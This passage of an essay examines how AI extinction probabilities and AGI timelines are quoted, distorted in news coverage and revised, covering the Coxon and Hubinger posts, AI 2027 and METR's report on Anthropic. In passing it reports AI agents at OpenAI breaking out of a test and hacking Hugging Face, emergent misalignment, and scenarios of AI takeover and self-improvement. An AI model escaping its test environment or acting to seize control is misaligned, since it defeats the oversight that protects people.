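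Behaviour is another check, but it's easy to misread. Diana wondered whether Kevin really believed his 60%, since he had just bought a Tesla. But someone who expects the world to end soon has good reason to spend money now, and Levin says that people with high numbers are spending theirs quickly. Retirement savings would be better evidence, and the user who goes by his gut has spent years asking people whether they still put money aside. Even saving for retirement doesn't prove that someone doubts their number, because a person at 60% still sees a 40% chance of growing old and has reason to prepare for it.

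### Announcing what changed

Some LessWrong users think the community should announce changes in p(doom) less often. One proposed this after a run of posts about "emergent misalignment", the finding that a language model trained to write insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. People kept saying that the news was good or bad for alignment, or that their p(doom) had gone up or down.

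He worried that gossip can carry only a couple of bits of information. If ten people explain why their p(doom) rose, each for a different reason, the only thing that spreads is that it rose. The number then becomes part of people's identities and loses its connection to the reasons behind it. He wanted people to announce the specific, testable things they now expected instead, for example that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour will strengthen many other kinds. He suggested spending less than 5% of conversations on p(doom), a figure he admitted he had made up.

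One commenter defended the number because it affects what people should do. They said they would act very differently with a p(doom) below 20%, since those worlds have different bottlenecks. Another commenter compared the situation to chess, where a player who knows they're losing should take more risks and complicate the game. Neither objection refutes the proposal, which is only that people mention the total less often.

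Another LessWrong user's example shows what the total can leave out. A naturally gloomy man starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then learns about a promising alignment technique and lowers them to 9 to 1. He will give his p(doom) as 90%, which sounds like despair, but if asked what has changed his mind lately, he will say that the technique cut his odds of extinction by a factor of eleven.

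## Quoting probabilities to persuade outsiders

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered him in an interview with The Guardian. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report on the interview, Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning.

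Hinton gives the number to persuade. It hardly matters for that purpose whether he says 10% or 20%, because either risk would be unacceptably high. The difference would matter a lot to someone using the figure in a calculation, and listeners can't tell from the number alone whether a speaker means it for persuasion or for calculation.

### Why a number works

A percentage sounds like a measurement. The percentages people see for drug side effects and flood risk are based on counts of past events. Nobody can make such a count for extinction by AI, but "10%" still sounds as if somebody had, and Huang objected to the authority this gives the number. "A serious risk" sounds less authoritative, but it is also easier to ignore because it could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in two.

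A number also lets people compare AI with risks they already refuse to take. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Punto Informatico's Italian article *Superintelligenza artificiale* gives the examples of a lift that falls one time in ten and a yoghurt with a 10% chance of being lethal. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a one-in-ten crash rate would mean 10,000 crashes a day.

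How persuasive a p(doom) figure is depends a lot on what the risk is compared to. A plane passenger gets only a trip in return for the risk and can take another flight. A patient with a fatal illness might well accept an operation that kills one patient in ten, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would rather compare it to surgery than to a flight. But passengers and patients decide for themselves, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who object. Axios also points out that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An outsider may mistake it for a known failure rate.

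When the speaker works at an AI company, the number also serves as insider testimony. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* addresses readers who doubt that AI could run out of control, arguing that we should listen when the companies themselves raise the alarm. Similarly, people would sooner believe that beer is dangerous if they heard it from a brewer than from a temperance campaigner. The argument works only if the insider knows something that outsiders don't and wouldn't say it if it weren't true, and critics dispute both conditions.

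### Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from large amounts of data. In a thread on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, without giving a percentage, that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

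The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low and that his worry was superintelligence that might arise once AI starts improving itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where he said there was no risk of extinction right now, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

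Coxon's first post had 169 million views when *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced it a week later. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days. Politicians also reacted faster this time. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence.

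Hubinger's number may not explain all this. The post with 169 million views didn't have a number in it, and Hinton had been quoting 10–20% for years to a much smaller reaction. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and by September 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Harford also mentions the hack as a possible reason, along with the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in Hubinger's post.

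Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

### How the figure travelled

Within days, news reports had attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. L'Express, a French-language paper in Canada, wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributed "over 10%" to Coxon and called him a top safety researcher. Leong's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, combined Coxon's resignation with Hubinger's ten-year timeframe. *Shut It Down*, from the South African site Briefly,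 correctly quoted Hubinger but described him as a former employee.

Read together, these reports merge Coxon and Hubinger into one safety researcher who quit his job to warn of a 10% risk. Coxon did quit, but he worked on making models more capable. The figure came from Hubinger, who works on safety and stayed in his job. The mistake makes the number more persuasive, because quitting is stronger evidence of sincerity than words alone. It also obscures the obvious question of why Hubinger would stay, given his estimate.

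Some coverage also replaced Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's, which was this decade. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's forecast correctly in the body, but the summary at the top says that "researchers" estimate a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) likewise opens with three researchers warning about this decade.

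Suppose, to keep it simple, that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and the danger is the same every year. The chance of extinction by the end of 2030, 4.3 years after he wrote, is then

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Going the other way, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over ten years. So a reader of the summary got a forecast more than twice as alarming as Hubinger's, although the percentage hadn't changed. (Hubinger probably doesn't think the danger is constant. If he expects most of it in the 2030s, the summary is even further off.)

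Headlines can also present one person's estimate as a collective one. The headline of *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish report in Yeni Akit, says "experts" put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but the article attributes the figure to one researcher, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Headlines were already simplifying estimates in 2023. That year, Paul Christiano told a podcast that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of that range in its headline.

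On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight*, asked Hinton if he too thought AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. She was asking about the Anthropic prediction, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* makes clear. Hinton said nobody knew how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". A later NDTV report says only that Hinton puts the chance at 10%, potentially within a decade.

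Someone who reads both Hubinger's post and that report will think that two experts independently arrived at 10% in ten years. Hinton had his own earlier figure of 10–20%, so he wasn't merely repeating someone else's answer, but he hadn't come up with the combination of 10% and ten years himself. DoNews reports that he told The Guardian 10–20% over the next few decades.

### Four figures of 10%

By the end of the month, readers could have come across at least four different claims with "10%" in them.

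| Whose figure | What would happen | Period | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | A personal estimate in a post on X |
| Hinton, about 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | His answer to a figure that a presenter put to him |
| Nanda, at least 10% | AI causes human extinction | None given in news reports | A personal estimate in a recorded interview |
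| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 10% | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | More than 270 experts |

The AI Impacts survey, with its median of 10%, also came out that September.

The MIT figure differs from the others. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but it's about one person in 8,000. An event could also meet the definition without killing anyone, such as a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage. NDTV introduces the figure by saying that not all estimates are so alarming. The outcome is milder, but the period is also half as long, and a reader who sees "10%" both times could easily miss both differences.

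NDTV may also have simplified the result, since IDM reported that the experts put 18 separate types of risk above 10% each. If IDM is right, the chance of at least one such catastrophe must also be above 10%. Either way, Hubinger's estimate is consistent with the MIT one. Extinction would involve far more than a million deaths, so anyone who puts its probability above 10% within ten years must give a catastrophe on MIT's definition at least the same probability over that period.

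### Interviews with lab staff

At the end of September, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released a series of video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes the project as an attempt to reach the public beyond the echo chamber of social media. Geoffrey Irving's coin toss comes from one of these interviews. In another, Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high".

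Nanda's comment avoids a problem in Hubinger's post. Someone used to p(doom) figures could hear "at least 10%" as moderate, and Punto Informatico notes that Nanda sounds almost like an optimist next to Irving. But Nanda also says what he thinks of his number, which makes clear that he doesn't mean it as reassurance.

SMARTmania reports that Palisade itself says the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the 12 people, Jeffrey Ladish, came from Anthropic, and he had already left.

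The interviews show that some well-placed people hold these views and will say so on camera, but not how common the views are among lab staff. Suppose the three companies have 10,000 researchers and engineers between them, and only 1% of these think extinction is at least 10% likely. That would still be 100 people, more than enough to fill 22 interviews. The open letter of July 2026 is better evidence of how common the views are, since Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies among its signers. But the signers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which someone with a p(doom) of 2% could also want.

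Palisade Research also has a stake in how the public sees AI. It says it regularly advises Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology industry, before his media appearances, and that it helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. So an organisation with a message chose whom to ask and which interviews to publish first, though this doesn't make anything in the videos untrue.

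### The suspicion of marketing

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people read his post either as a terrible blunder or as "fear marketing". On the second reading, the warning advertises the product, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful.

Another version of the suspicion is that AI companies want to shape regulation. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses them of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them instead of facing liability under existing laws. On the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog, one reader thought big labs want rules that make it harder for others to build advanced models. Another answered that the cost of computing power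 already keeps most rivals out, so rules would add little. The first replied that a start-up can buy chips more easily than it can build a specialised legal department.

Coxon had expected the charge and wrote in his thread that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before they get any stock, and that he left after four.

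That is a good answer to the charge of financial motives for Coxon, but not for Hubinger, who still works for Anthropic. In one of the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead told viewers they should definitely be suspicious of what she says, because the lab pays her.

A speaker's proposals are probably a better guide to their motives than their own account of them. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but not from the temporary ban on improving their models that Coxon suggested. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and should "just slow down". These are odd things to ask for on an employer's behalf. The companies' own calls for a slower pace are easier to reconcile with self-interest, since both released new models in the same month.

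Coxon's sincerity doesn't make him right, though, and his testimony is narrower than it first seems. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", though Bremmer had the time wrong and left out Coxon's years at OpenAI. But according to Mint, Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and was worried about what growing pressure would do. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but having worked with them doesn't establish whether they are right about superintelligence.

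Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accepts that the staff are sincere, and this makes him angrier. In his view, they are publicly describing a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't stop themselves from setting off, and saying they'll carry on anyway. He doesn't believe that agents built on today's language models could become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger is a narrow class of unsupervised agents with hacking tools, and that the companies could stop work on those at almost no cost to their projected revenue. He suspects the companies are motivated more by an ideology of technological salvation than by money.

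Newport rejects the argument behind Hubinger's 10% estimate but still suggests that Congress should step in. He learned something about the companies from the figure, but nothing about AI. Counting such reactions as agreement with the estimate will overstate how many people it convinced.

### King's case against numbers

Isaac King had argued by 2024, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, that quoting p(doom) to the general public is bad rhetoric because "explicit probabilities are just weird to most people". He adds that the claim that AI may kill everyone is also weird, and people who hear both at once tend to reject both. He had seen this happen on Twitter with accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They called p(doom) a made-up number, and when he explained how probability works, some ended up rejecting probability theory.

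King points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring their argument on probabilities. Scientists made the estimates but mostly kept them in academic settings. He advises getting people used to percentages where nothing is at stake ("60% I'll go to the party tonight") and talking about AI in ordinary language, with phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

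A commenter objected that people argue with accelerationists on Twitter to show onlookers which side has the better case, not to convert the accelerationists, and that onlookers can change their minds without losing face. King agreed about the onlookers but thought the same advice applied, since they'd be quicker to dismiss someone whose numbers sound like unearned confidence. The commenter also thought that plain language isn't enough. If you say that AI is risky, your opponent replies that every technology is risky and we're still here, and then you need probabilities to explain why AI is different. King answered that in this case the opponent has made probability relevant, so you didn't open with it.

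Coxon's thread is close to what King recommended, down to the phrase "gambling with our lives", and far more people saw it than any earlier p(doom). This supports King's advice a little. But journalists who wrote about Coxon still attached Hubinger's figure to him, which suggests that speakers who avoid giving a number may be linked to someone else's.

### What an experiment would need

Giving randomly chosen people different versions of the same message is one way to test whether numbers persuade. In Field's experiment, short warnings barely changed AI researchers' views. The experiment didn't test the effect of quoting p(doom), because it didn't compare a warning with the same warning plus a number. It was also tiny, with 87 people left at the end and only about 22 for each of the four texts. The study of the Harvard event compared opinions before and after the speakers, so any change could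 have come from anything they said.

A better test would vary the description of the risk and the speaker's job separately. Half the participants would read that AI "could kill everyone" and half that there is "a 10% chance" of it. Within each half, some would be told that the speaker works at an AI company and others that the speaker is a university professor. This would separate the effect of the number from the effect of insider testimony, which the events of September combined. Researchers should also question participants again a month later, since a shock can wear off.

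Such a study would have to be large. NDTV cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, which leaves little room for a message to raise support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 83% to 86%, that is roughly 2,300 readers per version, or 9,200 for all four. It would be more useful to ask about specific measures with less support, or about what people would give up for them.

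The wording of the number would need testing too. People give very different estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds than when asked for percentages, so "one in ten" and "10%" may also affect readers differently.

### Harford's question

Harford asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He worries partly that people who are busy with one risk stop watching others, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. He also thinks even an accurate forecast can be useless. His example is a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what form the computing would take. The growth turned out to be in laptops and game consoles. In the same way, a government with an accurate p(doom) still wouldn't know whether to worry first about engineered viruses or self-improving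 AI.

Fortune (2026) makes a related complaint that Coxon's post is one more doomsday warning that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The same complaint could be made about Hubinger's reply. GDN Online notes that he didn't explain how AI might wipe people out.

The *Newsnight* interview is a small piece of evidence on the other side. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Derbyshire checked that Hinton really meant 10% and said "Wow... oh my God". The number got her to ask how AI could wipe out humanity, but the useful part of the conversation came after that, when Hinton talked about engineered viruses, cyberattacks, and designing AI so that it won't want to get rid of us.

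## Timelines as statements of urgency

People quote a p(doom) to convey how serious the danger is, and a year to convey how little time is left. Listeners can judge the urgency by subtracting the time a response would take from the year given. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and AGI is coming in 2030, diplomats should start in 2027. If AGI is coming in 2027, they should have started in 2024, and now need something quicker than a treaty. Listeners can also work out who would have to deal with it. The US presidential term that began in January 2025 runs until January 2029, so it includes 2027 but not 2034. "A 10% chance this century" may be more frightening than either date, but it gives people little reason to start this month.

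### What a single year leaves out

Scott Alexander's timeline gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A government that wants safety rules in force before AGI arrives should focus on the 2027 figure, because a 25% chance of being too late is high. A student choosing a career should focus on the 2045 figure, because there is also a 25% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the time she is in her forties. If Alexander had to name one year, he could say 2034, but then the government would feel less urgency. He could say 2027 to get its attention, but he thinks there is only a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by then.

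A single year also ages badly. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else of interest. He has to drop the 25% he had put on the years up to then and scale up the rest. His chance of AGI by 2034 falls from 50% to

(50% − 25%) ÷ (100% − 25%) ≈ 33%

and his median moves to around 2040. Anyone who has kept track only of the years will think he has postponed AGI by six of them. Yet the new view follows from the old one, and he thought all along that this was the likelier outcome. If AGI does arrive by 2027, the probability goes to 100% instead, and the two cases balance:

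(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 33%) ≈ 50%

So an honest forecaster with a timeline like this will usually look like someone who keeps postponing the predicted end of the world.

### The title of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI automates coding and then AI research, which sets off an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems build ever more capable successors. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everybody. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team didn't think anyone had written a good scenario that played events all the way through. Such a scenario needs dates, and *AI 2027* mostly uses Kokotajlo's.

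*AI 2027* sets the intelligence explosion in 2027, which was Kokotajlo's median when writing began in the summer of 2024. By publication his median was 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, a co-author, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

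The choice is defensible because a story can follow only one path, and the most likely year is a natural one to pick. It was also explained openly on the day of publication. But far more people saw the title than the explanation, and they would judge the forecast by the year in the title.

### The "postponement"

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025. In August he put his median for AGI at the end of 2029. In the model the project released on 31 December, his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032.

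The press covered the revised forecast as a delay to the apocalypse. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, has a headline that begins "The end is coming later". It reported that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The years 2027 and 2034 referred to different milestones. Kokotajlo had thought 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion to start, and superintelligence would come later, so readers who compared 2034 with the year in the scenario's title would mistakenly see a seven-year delay. Antena 3 did mention that 2027 had only been the most likely year. Some coverage compared the old mode with the new median, which can create an apparent delay even when nobody has changed their forecast. Kokotajlo's mode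 and median were already a year apart when the scenario came out.

The new model did put full coding automation later than the old one had, but this delay was smaller than the apparent one. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. On 27 January the project published a post to correct what it called common misunderstandings. By then White House advisers and Gary Marcus, who had already called the scenario a work of fiction, were treating the new dates as a refutation.

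That was premature, since 2027 was still a year away and the new forecasts left a real chance of an intelligence explosion that year. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because every revision so far had moved the date later. An honest forecaster can produce that pattern, as Alexander's numbers show, but so can someone who is attached to the idea that AGI is near and revises only when forced to. One way to tell them apart is to see whether they ever move the date earlier when evidence points to faster progress.

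In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI automating coding in early 2027, nearly two years after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take nearly three years, so the project calculated a date in 2028. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, another of the graded measures, had since overtaken the prediction.

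In April the project reversed direction and moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August it estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The table lists the milestones separately. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, and it comes after the Automated Coder.

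| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Mode 2027, median 2028 | Median later |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

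Except in the first row, the dates are medians. Most of the movement between August and November came from one report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose time horizons the project had relied on, sent four researchers to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They interviewed staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

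The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

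These figures depend on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that even a doubling is much more important than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version.

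1. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now come three times as fast, since (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that figure. Cotra allows a range of two to three, which gives four to nine times.
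3. The easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster, so keeping up the pace takes more speed still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff using the best internal model similarly reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. If AI speeds up the people who improve AI, the next improvement should come sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation of that loop reaches superintelligence within a year.

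Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for rivals who wanted to go faster. That's a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that outsiders who change their timelines because of the report are deferring to METR.

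### 2027 again

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Our timelines have shortened". In the title, they wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Every forecaster on the team now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

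The team used METR's figures to estimate how much AI itself speeds up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put AI's contribution, or uplift, five months ahead of the original scenario. In February, uplift had been the measure furthest behind. It may have risen sharply in nine months, but the two comparisons also used different evidence, and the evidence for the second came from inside a single company.

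They then tried several ways to convert 1.7 into a date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The dates are broadly similar, but the methods rely on largely the same data from Anthropic.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November. When something that unlikely seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, and so may the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real is then

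(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

or 25%. The 80% and 10% are invented, and the forecasters had never trusted their model completely, so they were entitled to start from a higher figure. They also had other evidence. Still, someone who had believed the model in August should have found the report surprising enough to doubt it a little.

Lifland and colleagues published the post quickly because of the urgency and warned that it might contain modelling errors. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The year served the same purpose in November 2026 as in April 2025, but it was now a median instead of a mode, and it referred to a narrower milestone. "After all" suggests that the original forecast had come true. The forecast event had not happened yet, so it was as premature to call the forecast correct as it had been to call it refuted in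 January.

### How much the November evidence supports

Anthropic's recent acceleration can also be explained without any help from AI. In late 2024, models trained to reason step by step roughly doubled the pace of progress across the frontier, and most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist asks why the new jump isn't simply the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later at a different company. If it is, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new speed, as OpenAI's did, whereas it should keep getting faster if AI is driving it. The scores up to October fit both explanations, and the next year of scores should help to distinguish them.

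OpenAI published its measurements on 18 November. Its version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher. Epoch AI's baseline already includes the jump from reasoning models, which partly explains why OpenAI's speed-up is much smaller than Anthropic's.

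OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also covers how much its researchers rely on AI agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person worth

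1 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.7

people. This is nowhere near 12. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, and staff may not like to tell a survey that they would trade away more of their colleagues. But the two companies' employees do similar jobs, and a sevenfold gap is a good reason to be careful with either figure. Ramez Naam's comparison of test results with real work at OpenAI and Google points the same way.

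Paul Christiano was less cautious, saying, for himself and not for OpenAI's board, that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls an overthrow by May an outlier view and reports that most people even in this community expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. It also points out how small the community is; Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married. Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project were all responding to METR's report, so a reader who counts three separate alarms will count some of the same evidence three times.

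If Christiano is wrong, people will be alive to check his forecast when the deadline passes. But "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and a quiet May would be much stronger evidence against 40% than against 5%. Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control within three to twelve months is similarly vague. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction and others use it for something much milder.

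The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wasn't surprised by the report and wondered why so many people were. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration publicly for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz thought that people who greatly revised their views were probably wise to do so, but that needing such a revision showed they had made a mistake before.

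Mowshowitz is right about people who hadn't been paying attention. Others had heard the companies' claims but discounted them, which made some sense when Anthropic was about to sell shares. METR has less to gain, so hearing it from METR gave these people new evidence, even if the claim is old. Mowshowitz puts an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

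### What a missed date costs

In *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that public warnings about AI had succeeded too soon. The coverage made the danger sound very close, and if years passed without a disaster, people might decide the warnings had been hype and stop listening before the dangerous systems arrived.

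"Consider chilling out in 2028", a LessWrong post, proposes that if the situation feels basically the same in 2028, people in the community should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It suggests that they will probably say instead that timelines turned out a little longer and AGI is just around the corner.

Whether they should reconsider depends on what they said beforehand. Alexander's chance of AGI by 2034 would fall only to 33%, so he could continue much as before. Someone who now gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 would have more to explain, and could usefully write the explanation in advance. The post's test may be too easy to escape, because AI agents already do much of the research at AI companies, so 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025 even if nothing dramatic happens.

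*AI 2027* provides one piece of evidence on how much influence a forecaster loses when a predicted date slips. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, nine months after the headlines about a postponement, so the episode didn't end his access to policymakers. But by then Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hack had made politicians much more interested in AI risk, and they might have invited almost anyone with his profile. His dates had also started moving earlier again. A better test would be a year in which forecasts move later and nothing alarming happens.

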